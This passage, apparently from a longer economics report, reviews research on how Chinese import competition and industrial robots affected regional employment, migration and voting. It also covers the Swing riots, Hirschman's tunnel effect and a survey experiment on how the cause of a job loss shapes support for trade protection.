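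The table applies their estimates to a zone with 100,000 working-age adults in 2000 and exposure one standard deviation above average. Each figure is the difference from a zone of the same size with average exposure.

| Movement of people between 2000 and 2019 | Effect on jobs in the zone |
|---|---|
| More people who were under 18 in 2000 took jobs there | +1,680 |
| More adults who had no recorded job in 2000 took jobs there | +1,040 |
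| Fewer workers left for jobs in other zones | +290 |
| Fewer workers came from jobs in other zones | −580 |
| More workers stopped working | −420 |
| Workers turned 65 (the remainder) | +100 |
| Total | +2,110 |

The table leaves out workers who switch sectors within a zone, because they don't change its total. But they help show whether factory workers found new work nearby. The net number of people moving from manufacturing to other sectors was only about 200 higher than in an average zone.

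### The jobs came back, but for other people

By 2010, this exposed zone had lost about 800 factory jobs and gained about 500 others. By 2019, it had lost 1,400 factory jobs and gained 3,500 others. The regional lag, measured in jobs, was therefore a little over ten years.

The share of adults with jobs did not recover. In 2019 it was still about one percentage point lower than in an average zone, because the population had grown faster than employment. If 75,000 of a zone's 100,000 adults worked in 2000, its employment rate was 75%. Adding 2,100 jobs and 4,200 adults would lower the rate to 74%, even though more people had jobs.

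More than half of the new jobs outside manufacturing were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These industries pay similar workers less than manufacturing does. Of the net gain in jobs, 62% were in the bottom third of the national wage distribution for 2000, adjusted for inflation, and 6% were in the top third.

Women took about three-quarters of the additional jobs, and college graduates took more than 95%. US-born Hispanics and immigrants, many of them Asian, also gained a large share. Employment of US-born white and Black workers without degrees fell. Overall employment of people without degrees did not catch up with that in average zones until 2019.

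More than half of the decline in factory jobs also came from fewer young people going into manufacturing. The German robot study found a very similar pattern.

Exposed zones might have differed from other zones before Chinese imports grew. Autor and colleagues found no link between exposure and the number of children in a zone in 2000, so a larger number of local children doesn't explain the extra young workers. Young workers also began arriving in larger numbers only about ten years after the shock, which suggests a response to it. But accounting for each zone's population growth between 1970 and 1990 lowers their estimate of the additional growth in the working-age population from 5% to 3%.

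The results on migration are less certain, because the job records begin in 2000 and don't show how many people moved before then. The gap in departures between exposed and average zones appeared within two years. If people in furniture towns had always been less likely to leave, part of that gap would have existed without Chinese imports.

### The original factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed the people who worked in manufacturing in 2000, wherever they went. In 2010, about 10 fewer per 1,000 had jobs among those from the exposed zone than among those from an average zone. By 2019, the difference had shrunk to about 3 per 1,000, excluding workers over 64.

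Most of the change was in where they worked. About 12 fewer were still in manufacturing in the same zone, 16 fewer had jobs in another zone, and 25 more worked outside manufacturing in the same zone. So workers who lost factory jobs typically took other work nearby, often in a lower-paying industry.

Workers who started with low or middle earnings did worst. They became less likely to rise into the top third of earnings, and middle earners became more likely to fall into the bottom third. Even middle earners who kept a manufacturing job in the same zone were less likely to reach the top third. High earners lost jobs in the first decade but had almost caught up by 2019.

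These differences look small partly because they average over every factory worker in a zone, including those whose products never competed with Chinese ones. Earlier research that Autor and colleagues cite compared similar workers across industries and found that earnings grew more slowly for those in import-competing industries in the United States, Finland, Germany and Britain.

For these workers, the temporal lag had not ended after nineteen years, even though their zone had gained back more jobs than it lost. The zone resembles the imaginary county with a new hospital and a new software firm, except that its new jobs are worse.

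The standard prediction was that workers would leave, as Blanchard and Katz had found for earlier regional shocks. Autor and colleagues give three possible reasons why they stayed:

- Moving costs money and takes people away from family and friends.
- Falling house prices and government benefits made it cheaper to stay.
- The places they might have moved to could have been losing factory jobs too.

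The study does not test these against each other.

It also does not establish what paid for the new jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest that retired factory workers brought in money from outside through Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. That money would support clinics and pharmacies, whose younger staff would need schools for their children. The growth in the numbers of children and old people fits this account. If it is right, part of the recovery depended on federal spending, and a country with smaller pensions might see a weaker recovery.

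### Losses that kept growing in Brazil

Brazil cut its import tariffs in the early 1990s. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, found that the regions whose industries lost the most protection had prolonged declines in earnings and employment in the formal sector (jobs registered with the government) relative to other regions. The effect on regional earnings was three times as large after twenty years as after ten.

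An earlier version, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, finds that more people in the affected regions were out of work at first. Later they found jobs, but in the informal sector, where workers lack the protections of a registered job. The size of the working-age population did not change in response to the shock. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak report that the losses grew for more than a decade and began to level off only in the late 2000s.

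Slow migration would explain why the loss lasted, but the loss also grew, so local demand for labour must have kept falling. Autor and colleagues cite the Brazilian work as an example of how decline can reinforce itself, as firms that benefited from being near each other close or move away. For instance, if a region loses its largest textile mill, the repair shop that depended on it may close three years later, making the area less attractive to the remaining mills.

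Brazil's experience shows that a regional gap can widen with ten more years of waiting, but it does not show what would have happened in the United States without Medicare or immigration, because the two countries had different shocks and different data. Among rich countries, according to the research that Autor and colleagues review, import competition caused large manufacturing losses in the United States and Britain, whose exports to China grew little, and smaller losses in Germany and Switzerland, whose exports to China grew greatly. Japanese regions that faced a lot of Chinese imports gained jobs, because their firms bought cheaper parts and exported more. Strong exports may also partly explain why Germany and Japan did better than the United States after adopting robots.

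### Gains inside firms and in shops

Some American companies that lost factory jobs to Chinese competition added jobs in services. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied this in *The China Shock Revisited*, an unpublished 2024 paper that Autor and colleagues discuss. The paper found that about 40% of the jobs that trade shifted from manufacturing to other sectors between 1997 and 2007 moved between workplaces of the same firm. A company might close a plant in North Carolina and open a design office in California. The paper also found that the shift towards services was strongest in places with a well-educated population.

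This is good evidence that not every lost factory job is a loss to the country, but it also helps explain why the local losses lasted. The firm survives and its owners may do well, but the new jobs are in another region. Autor and colleagues add that few of the original factory workers can have taken those jobs, because so few later changed sector or worked in a different zone.

Autor and colleagues cite work by Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager, among others, that found Chinese imports also lowered consumer prices in the United States. As with robots, comparing commuting zones misses most of this gain.

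Even a modest fall in prices could outweigh the average loss of pay. Suppose Chinese imports reduce the cost of living by 1%. A worker who keeps her $40,000 job saves $400 a year. If her pay falls by 0.8%, the difference between more and less exposed zones in the 2013 study, she loses $320 and is $80 better off. Her neighbour, who loses a $40,000 job and finds one that pays $30,000, saves about $300 but is still $9,700 worse off.

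Most Americans could therefore have gained from Chinese imports even if all the estimates of local job losses are right. Whether trade with China was good for the country depends heavily on how much it lowered prices. But the finding that the original workers did not recover holds regardless, since no plausible fall in prices would make up for a lost factory wage.

### The same regions after robots and after imports

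In *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022) studied robots and Chinese imports in the same 722 zones from 1990 to 2015. Robots were concentrated in the Midwest, while import competition was strongest in the Southeast and Northeast. The correlation between the two kinds of exposure was only 0.06, so researchers can estimate their effects separately.

Robots slowed local population growth, but imports did not. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the growth of a zone's working-age population by 0.78 percentage points per decade, compared with average growth of 9.3%. Growth slowed because fewer people moved in, almost four fewer for each robot, not because more residents left. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found only weak evidence of a smaller population. Faber and colleagues get a clearer result mainly because they use full population counts instead of samples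 and control more flexibly for other trends.

The explanation seems to lie in jobs outside manufacturing. Both shocks reduced manufacturing employment, but robots also reduced employment in shops, construction and business services, by about as much in percentage terms as in manufacturing. Imports did not reduce jobs outside manufacturing, and may have increased them. Many of the jobs that disappeared after robots arrived were skilled, and skilled people respond more to job losses. For each 1% fall in a group's employment caused by robots, the group's local population fell by 0.60% among people with at least some college education and by 0.27% among people without any.

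As a check, Faber and colleagues divided zones by how specialised they were in services in 1990. Chinese imports increased employment outside manufacturing and attracted newcomers in zones with many service jobs, but reduced total employment in the others.

Faber and colleagues suggest that robots and imports had different effects on services because they saved firms different amounts of money. In their model, a firm that saves a lot by buying cheap foreign parts can expand and buy more local services. A firm that saves little by installing robots needs fewer workers but does not grow enough to make up for it. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that machines only slightly cheaper than workers do the most harm. The model takes the size of the savings from other studies, so it shows only that this explanation could work.

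Autor and colleagues found that fewer workers moved to exposed zones from jobs elsewhere after import competition rose, but Faber and colleagues found no such fall. The two studies count different people. Autor and colleagues count workers who had a job in one zone in 2000 and in another later. Faber and colleagues use changes of address on tax returns, which also cover many people without jobs. Neither study found that workers left exposed zones in large numbers after either shock.

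Combining many studies gives a more favourable picture of technology. In *Unpacking the Nexus*, Terzidis, Brakman and colleagues (2025) collected 397 estimates of technology's effect on employment and 355 of trade's effect, from 56 studies of advanced economies. They conclude that technology increases employment for both low-skilled and high-skilled workers, while trade reduces it for low-skilled workers.

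The effects are small. A 10% increase in technology raises low-skilled employment by about 0.25% and high-skilled employment by about 0.5% relative to medium-skilled employment. A 10% increase in trade lowers low-skilled employment by about 1% relative to medium-skilled employment. Medium-skilled workers fare worst when technology increases, much as they did in the American commuting zones where computers replaced office work.

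This does not establish that automation is safer than trade, for two reasons. First, "technology" here includes new products, which create work more often than new production methods do, so the result is only weak evidence about robots alone. Second, the main conclusions are predictions of what an ideal study would find. Terzidis and colleagues chose the features of that study themselves, including publication in a journal as prominent as any in their sample and trade between a European and a developing country. Other reasonable choices could give different answers, especially for the United States.

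### What carries over to automation

The clearest lesson for automation is that a place can recover even if the workers who lost their jobs there do not. The same can happen when machines rather than imports displace workers, if newcomers fill the new jobs more easily than the people who lost the old ones, as young women did after telephone companies automated their operators' work.

Low migration probably carries over too, since robots did not cause residents to leave either. This may be less true of AI, because research cited by Faber and colleagues suggests that it will affect highly skilled workers the most. If those workers lose jobs in one city, they may be more likely to move to another than the workers displaced by robots or imports were, which would spread the loss more evenly across cities.

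The fate of the original workers may differ more. American workers exposed to Chinese competition lost their jobs in large part because factories closed. A factory that automates often stays open and grows, and it can give its workers other tasks, as German factories did. But if a competitor closes because it did not automate, its workers are in much the same position as those who lost their jobs to imports.

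In the United States, robots reduced employment in local services, while Chinese imports did not. This evidence on jobs does not support the expectation that an automated plant that stays open does less damage to the surrounding town than a plant that closes. Whether a town does better with automation than with import competition seems to depend on how much the machines save and whether the plant expands, as well as on whether it survives.

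The timing of the American recovery may not apply to automation. China's share of the American market for manufactured goods rose from 2% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007 and then stopped growing, so exposed zones had several years to adjust before employment recovered. Automation may not pause like that. A zone that loses factory jobs to robots in one decade could lose office jobs to software in the next, before the factory workers have recovered.

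## Votes and unrest after automation and trade shocks

During the Swing riots of 1830–32, named after an invented "Captain Swing", labourers and craftsmen in 45 counties committed more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine breaking and violence against the authorities. Most English farm labourers could not vote at the time. Economists have since tested whether new machines caused this unrest, and whether robots and Chinese imports have had a comparable effect on people who can vote.

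### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husk. Hand threshing had supplied up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Farmers bought more of them after 1810, as the machines became cheaper and more reliable.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, counted threshing machines in newspaper advertisements and farming surveys and matched the counts with riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one. Where the machines had spread, winter unemployment was also higher (7.6% compared with 5.5%) while summer unemployment was about the same, as one would expect if the machines took away winter work.

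Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, which would hide part of the effect, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew more wheat on light soil than on heavy clay. Light-soil parishes had about twice as many machines as heavy-soil parishes, and about twice as many riots. Before 1830, light-soil parishes had no more unrest than others.

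The soil comparison implies more than six extra riots for each extra recorded machine, while the simple comparison implies only about 0.4. But the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in advertisements for one. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, a parish with one more recorded machine had about nine more in total, and each machine led to roughly 0.7 riots. In the soil comparison, anything else that hurt wheat labourers in 1830, such as a poor wheat harvest, would also look like an effect of the machines.

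Other jobs nearby seem to have reduced the unrest. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, which left labourers with nowhere to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method does not work well when the parishes are split into smaller groups.

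They also explain why later automation might cause less unrest. Threshing machines largely eliminated the winter earnings of farm labourers, who were the largest group of workers in most English counties. The telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches were a much smaller group. Threshing machines also created no skilled jobs, since women and boys operated them with horses.

An earlier version of the study reported that adoption of new technology and patent numbers fell for decades in the areas with riots. The published article does not include this result, so the finding is weak evidence that rioters can slow automation.

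### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency in 2016. They used each commuting zone's mix of industries to estimate how many robots it gained between 2011 and 2015. They compared these estimates with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. A county at the 75th percentile for robot growth gained about 0.66 more robots per thousand workers than one at the 25th, and its Republican share rose by 1.3 percentage points more.

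Counties that gained more robots also tended to be more rural and less educated. The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points when Frey and colleagues adjust for these differences, Chinese imports and shifts in each state. Their preferred estimate, which uses each zone's job mix from 1980, is about 0.9 points. The Republican share rose by 5.9 points in the average county, so most of the increase had other causes.

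The election was so close that even a small effect might have changed the winner. Frey and colleagues calculate that if the growth in robots had been 95% lower, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. But in this calculation she wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 points, and without it she loses the election. With the smaller estimate of 0.4 points, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton.

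The calculation also estimates the effect of robots only from differences between counties, so it leaves out any effect they had on voters everywhere.

The industries buying robots may also have been struggling for some other reason. To address this, Frey and colleagues tried using European robot figures, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had, but after all their adjustments these predicted American robot adoption too poorly to be useful.

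A single election can't show what these voters wanted, either. Trump was both a nationalist and the candidate of the party out of power. A laid-off welder might have voted for him because he promised to protect American jobs, or because a Democrat was president when the welder lost his job.

### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

Comparing elections across many countries makes it easier to separate these motives, because different parties were in power. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. It compares each district only with others in the same country and election, so a national recession or an unpopular prime minister cannot explain the differences.

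One study measured how many robots each region's industries had added in the two years before an election, and predicted that number from robot adoption in other countries. Radical-right parties, which are nationalist and usually hostile to immigration, won 5.7% of the vote on average. Their share was 1.8 percentage points higher in regions where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher.

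Without the prediction from other countries, the estimate is about 0.8 points. Anelli and colleagues expected this lower figure because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may be more content with mainstream parties. If that explanation is right, the larger estimate is more credible, but it is more than double the one produced by the other method.

Regional results can also hide much larger changes among individuals. Suppose robots make 30% of a region's voters worse off, and these voters become 6 points more likely to support the radical right. Robots make another 30% better off, perhaps because they are engineers, and these voters become 4 points less likely to support it. The region's radical-right vote rises by only 0.6 points, even though robots have affected the political views of 60% of its voters.

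Measuring a person's exposure is harder than it sounds. If a man loses a job at a car plant and becomes a cleaner in a restaurant, his current occupation suggests that robots hardly threaten him. The same is true of his son, who would once have joined him at the plant and now delivers food. Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs people would probably have had before the robots arrived. The calculation has three steps:

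- From labour surveys of the early 1990s, they estimated how likely someone of a given age, sex, education and region was to work in each occupation.
- They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that occupation, and added the results.
- They multiplied the total by the recent growth in robots in the person's country.

Suppose half of the men with little schooling in a region used to be machine operators, a job with a score of 0.9, and half were carers, a job with a score of 0.3. The men's vulnerability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If one in ten female graduates in the region was an operator and the rest were carers, the women's vulnerability is 0.36. When the number of robots in the country grows by 20%, each group's exposure is its vulnerability multiplied by 0.2, which is 0.12 for the men and 0.072 for the women.

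In survey data on about 98,000 voters, people whose exposure to automation was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. The difference was 1.3 points when the automation scores were based on how much workers expected technology to reduce jobs.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) uses data from 13 countries between 1999 and 2015 to study how exposure to robot adoption affects voting. According to a summary by Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. In Lombardy in 2006, the gap between the most and least exposed people was just over 3 points. In the Nord region of France in 2002, where exposure was much more unequal, it was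 up to 6.5 points.

| Study | Groups compared | Difference in vote |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | US counties at the 75th and 25th percentiles | 0.9 points, Republican |
| Anelli and colleagues, 2019, districts | One standard deviation of exposure | 1.8 points, radical right |
| Anelli and colleagues, 2019, individuals | One standard deviation of exposure | 1.3 to 2.8 points, radical right |
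| Anelli and colleagues, 2021, individuals | People at the 75th and 25th percentiles | 3.5 points, radical right |

The last two rows are closer than they look. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 25th and 75th percentiles are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, so 3.5 points across that distance is about 2.6 points per standard deviation.

The individual results have a weakness that the regional ones don't. Everyone in a country faces the same national growth in robots at a given election, so the 2019 study compares people who differ in age, sex, education and region. Less-educated men, for example, may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. When Anelli and colleagues adjusted for occupation, general values and attitudes to gay rights, the effect fell by about a quarter. Adjusting for long-term trends in each region reduced it by less than a tenth. These checks make it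 likely that part of the effect comes from robots, but they can't rule out that education shapes votes in ways the survey didn't measure.

The same surveys provide some evidence about legitimacy. People who were more exposed were less satisfied with their government and with the way democracy worked in their country, and they felt less able to influence politics. Dissatisfaction with democracy is more worrying for legitimacy than dissatisfaction with the government.

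### Why the left gained so little

Anelli and colleagues found that voters exposed to automation moved away from the mainstream left and the free-market right and towards the protectionist right, even though workers who lose income to machines might be expected to vote for parties that promise to redistribute it. They also cite two studies in which workers in easily automated occupations wanted the government to do more about inequality. The protectionist left made no measurable gains in their data. In their 2021 study, exposure raised support for the radical left, but by much less than for the radical right.

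The weakening of trade unions may explain part of this, because unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot adoption reduced the share of workers in unions by over 14% in western European regions. Most of the decline came from jobs moving from industries with strong unions to industries with weak ones. The mainstream left also does better in districts with more union members. The paper is a draft and does not establish that exposed workers would have voted for the left if their unions had survived.

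Left-wing parties had also moved closer to the centre on economic policy, and tight public budgets made promises of compensation less believable. Whom workers blame for their losses probably matters too, since those who blame immigrants or foreign competition have little reason to vote for a party that favours open borders.

### Chinese imports moved votes the same way

In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied Chinese imports and elections in 15 western European countries from 1988 to 2007. Regions whose industries faced more Chinese competition shifted towards nationalist and radical-right parties, as regions with more robots did. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021) reviewed the wider research and concluded that globalisation caused at least part of the backlash against it. They attributed this effect to lasting losses among people who find it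 hard to change jobs.

The American evidence is less uniform. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) examined elections from 2000 to 2016. Counties that faced more Chinese competition shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. In congressional elections, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a nonwhite majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The political effect of job losses also depended on which party voters already trusted.

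In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Clinton if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Frey and colleagues reached the same conclusion about robots. Both could be right, because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so anything that shifted the margin by a point could have changed the result. Robots or imports could therefore have decided the election while having little influence on most voters.

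Robots and imports are probably separate shocks, since they hit mostly different American regions and Frey and colleagues adjusted for imports. Both moved votes to the right, though only robots reduced employment in local shops and services. Voters may therefore be reacting more to something the shocks share, such as lost factory jobs, than to total local employment.

### The workers who gained, and people who stop voting

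In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed individual British workers between 1997 and 2017 as their industries acquired more computer equipment and software. They compared each person with his or her own past, so fixed traits such as upbringing can't explain the results.

Most workers gained, as wages rose for people with middle or high levels of education and unemployment did not rise much. Those who gained became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives and to support whichever party was in government. Some unskilled workers were increasingly drawn to right-wing populists, but they were a minority. Gallego and colleagues conclude that technology divides voters and probably adds to polarisation, while keeping a large group content with the existing system.

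This is consistent with the robot studies. An accountant whose firm buys better software and a welder whose firm buys a robot both see their work automated, but only the accountant is likely to get a raise. The British study also covers only people who stayed in the labour market, so it leaves out those who gave up looking for work, as many Americans did because of robots. This omission probably makes the balance of winners and losers look somewhat better than it was.

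People who lose out may also stop voting. They have less money and more urgent problems, and they may feel that politics can't help them. This fits the findings that exposed Europeans felt less able to influence politics and that turnout was higher among British workers who gained.

Abstention also makes election results harder to interpret. Suppose 800 people vote in a town and 100 of them (12.5%) choose a radical-right party. If 100 supporters of other parties stay at home next time, the radical-right share rises to 14.3%, although nobody has changed sides. In a district study, this would appear as a shift to the right. Surveys of individuals can distinguish abstention from switching parties, but only if they include nonvoters. The surveys that Anelli and colleagues used for party choice include only people who named a party.

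Job and income losses do not always help the right, either. In a review cited by Gallego and colleagues, Yotam Margalit found that such losses have variously led people to vote against the government, support radical parties, support the left or not vote. Margalit concluded that researchers knew little about when to expect each response.

### Culture, immigration and declining places

Some political scientists think culture explains populist voting better than economics does. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart attribute support for authoritarian populists mainly to older and less-educated people who reject the spread of liberal social values. Diana Mutz's *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) used surveys of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016, and found that people whose own finances had worsened were not noticeably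 more likely to move towards Trump. Concern about the status of white Americans and of the United States predicted that shift better. The sociologist Stephen Morgan re-examined her data and argued that economic interests mattered as well.

If exposure to robots adds 2 or 3 percentage points to the radical right's vote share, which ranges from almost nothing to over 20% across places and years, other causes must account for most of the variation. PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that the researchers describe automation as one of several causes.

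But studies that treat culture and economics as competing explanations can understate the effect of economics. Suppose a layoff makes a man more hostile to immigrants, which leads him to vote for the radical right. A researcher who compares only people with equally hostile views will find that the layoff made no difference. In the 2021 study, the effect of automation persisted after adjustments for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and traditional values, so culture can't account for all of that effect.

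Andrés Rodríguez-Pose offers another reason why personal finances may predict votes poorly. In *The Revenge of the Places That Don't Matter* (2018), he argues that anti-establishment voting comes more from places in long decline than from poor people as such. A retired teacher with a secure pension may be angry that her town has lost its mill, hospital and bus service and that her children had to move away. A poorer person in a growing city has less reason to think the country has abandoned the place where he lives.

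In *The Geography of EU Discontent* (2020), Lewis Dijkstra, Hugo Poelman and Rodríguez-Pose analysed results from more than 63,000 electoral districts. They found that votes for parties opposed to European integration were mainly linked to local economic and industrial decline, together with low employment and less education.

However, district results do not show who cast the votes. In a declining town, the same result could come from secure pensioners or unemployed welders. The individual-level data on robot exposure suggest that personal risk matters too, because more exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right than others in the same region. If place matters as much as Rodríguez-Pose thinks, a long regional lag can also turn people against the establishment when they have personally lost nothing to automation.

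### How soon votes move, and whether they move back

English farmers bought threshing machines in growing numbers from about 1810, but parishes suited to the machines showed no additional unrest before 1830. Riots broke out that year amid a bad harvest, wet weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Records of earlier riots are patchy and may hide some unrest, but the pattern suggests that a grievance can build for twenty years before it leads to visible unrest.

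The robot studies link votes to robots installed in the previous two to four years, but they are weaker evidence of a much faster response than that short window suggests. Car makers, for example, kept adding robots for decades, so regions with many new robots usually had many old ones. Voters there could have been reacting to a job lost the year before or fifteen years before.

The timing of the political response is easier to see with Chinese imports, because their share of the American market had stopped growing by 2010. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi found that areas exposed to these imports had begun to shift politically before 2016, and that the shift was still visible that year. The political effect therefore lasted at least six years after import competition levelled off.

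The reaction seems to be stronger when the economy is weak. Ugolini estimates that one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports adds 6.3 points to the vote for protectionist right-wing parties in a European country with no economic growth, but 1.3 points in a country growing at about 4%. People seem to react less when they have other options, as with the parishes near manufacturing towns. If so, automation that looks politically harmless during a boom could cause a backlash in the next recession.

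It is much less clear whether votes shift back when jobs return. Jobs in American areas hurt by Chinese imports began to recover after 2010, and those areas still favoured Trump in 2016. But 2016 may have been too early for votes to shift back, since employment rates in those areas had not recovered even by 2019. The new jobs also went mostly to people other than the original factory workers. A young nurse moving to town gives a former furniture worker who now earns less in a shop little reason to change his vote. If the nurse votes differently from him, the town's results may shift back while he remains as dissatisfied as before, but if she is an immigrant who can't vote, her arrival won't change the results.

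Evidence from British workers who gained from computers suggests that people reward governments when their own situation improves. People who lost jobs might therefore return to their former parties if their own situation recovered. Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*, expect future voting to depend on how severe new shocks are, how long the costs of adjustment last and what parties offer. What parties offer could prevent voters from returning even after a full recovery, because a party that first attracts people over lost jobs can keep them with its positions on immigration or crime.

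## Surveys and experiments on blame, patience and fairness

Election results show how people voted after robots or imports arrived, but not whom they blamed or how long they had been willing to wait. Researchers can ask about both in surveys. In a survey experiment, they also give randomly chosen groups different texts to read before asking everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the texts.

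### The tunnel effect

People who gain nothing from economic growth often tolerate it for years and then turn against it. To explain this, Hirschman and Rothschild (1973) compared a growing economy to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way, in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*. When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect their turn to come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and some eventually cross the double line between the lanes.

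Hirschman and Rothschild call the drivers' early good mood the tunnel effect. Their argument has five steps:

- People's satisfaction depends on the income they expect as well as the income they have.
- They know little about their own future, so they treat other people's progress as evidence about it.
- When a neighbour does better, they expect to do better too, and this hope can outweigh their envy.
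- The hope fades if their own income stays the same.
- Once envy outweighs the remaining hope, they are less satisfied than they were at the start, even though they have lost no income.

Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how the timing works. Suppose other people's incomes grow at a rate g while a worker's own income does not change. In slightly simplified notation, the change in the worker's satisfaction after t years is

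(H·e^(−ht) − E) × g·t

where H is the initial strength of hope, h is how fast it fades, and E is the strength of envy. If hope starts three times as strong as envy and halves every seven years, satisfaction rises for almost five years and then falls. After about eleven years it is back where it started, and it keeps falling. Faster growth makes both the rise and the fall larger but doesn't change the dates. These numbers are only an illustration, since the paper does not estimate how fast hope fades in any real country.

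In this account, people turn against the system without a recession or other outside event, so governments may get no warning and may mistake the early calm for lasting consent.

### When people are patient

Patience depends mainly on whether people can imagine themselves among those who are gaining. Hirschman and Rothschild expect little patience where most of the gains go to foreigners or to one ethnic group, religion or region. A shared experience such as a war can make people more patient. Close families can too, because parents may accept poor jobs if they expect their children to have better ones.

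People's tolerance for inequality also depends on why they think others succeed. Someone who thinks a neighbour got ahead by luck may hope to be lucky next, but has no reason for hope if he thinks the neighbour had connections. Hirschman and Rothschild therefore expect less tolerance for inequality when a few large firms come to dominate an economy, because the people left out start to blame the system instead of bad luck.

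Some people expect to lose when others gain. This is likely in a community that believes there is only a fixed amount to share. These people may be worried about their own income rather than envious.

Automation can make people both hopeful and worried. A bank clerk whose cousin gets a job at a software firm may think her prospects have improved. If the bank across the street replaces its clerks with software, she has good reason to think they have worsened.

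Many of the American factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports had little reason to be patient. The new jobs in their towns went mostly to college graduates, so a former furniture worker without a degree could see others getting ahead but had little chance of doing so himself. He might still have hoped that his daughter would get one of those jobs.

### Tests of the tunnel effect

Hirschman and Rothschild cite a 1961 survey in the favelas, or slums, of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half of the residents said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it had not changed. Yet most said that the growth of industry had benefited people like them, usually because friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found jobs. The survey is good evidence that people can be hopeful without gaining personally, but it was taken at one moment, so it can't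 show whether the hope later turned to anger.

Claudia Senik tested the idea more directly in *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), using surveys that followed Russians through the 1990s. People were more satisfied with their lives when others with similar qualifications earned more. In a later comparison of countries, she found a similar pattern in eastern Europe and the United States, but not in western Europe, where people had less chance of moving up. This fits the condition that people must be able to imagine themselves among those getting ahead.

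There is less evidence about when patience runs out. Developing Economics' *Revisiting Hirschman's Tunnel Effect and its relevance for China* (2018) describes a Chinese public that seemed content with rising inequality, but it gives no date by which that tolerance would end. Ballard-Rosa, Goldstein and Rudra (2021) link globalisation to a growing fear among Americans that they will never do as well as their parents, and argue that this loss of confidence has changed their attitudes on many issues. That resembles the later stage of the tunnel effect, but fading hope is hard to separate from actual losses because many of the same people experienced both.

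### Does the cause of a job loss matter?

In the tunnel, drivers become angry when they suspect foul play. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested whether people's reactions to the same job losses also depend on the cause. In mid-2018 they recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed 5,685 responses.

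Most participants read a short news article about a garment factory whose closure threatened 900 jobs. Each version of the article gave one of six causes but described the same consequences for the workers. A control group read about the factory's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses. Everyone then chose one response for the federal government: do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

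The table shows the percentage who chose import restrictions. The last two columns cover people who had supported Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump in 2016, leaving out those who only leaned towards one.

| Cause of the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| New technology | 14% | 8% | 25% |
| Falling demand | 15% | 9% | 29% |
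| Bad management | 10% | 5% | 22% |
| Outsourcing to France | 23% | 14% | 45% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 29% | 16% | 56% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia, with labour abuses there | 29% | 19% | 50% |

Financial help was the most popular choice, at about 70% both in the control group and among those who read about a closure. Reading about a closure mainly shifted people from favoring no action to favoring import restrictions. Replacing "France" with "Cambodia" added six percentage points to support for restrictions.

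Reading that technology, rather than imports, had closed a garment factory increased participants' support for import restrictions by five points. Participants had no option to tax machines or slow their adoption, and some may have thought that restricting imports would help garment workers whatever had closed the factory. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily show misplaced blame.

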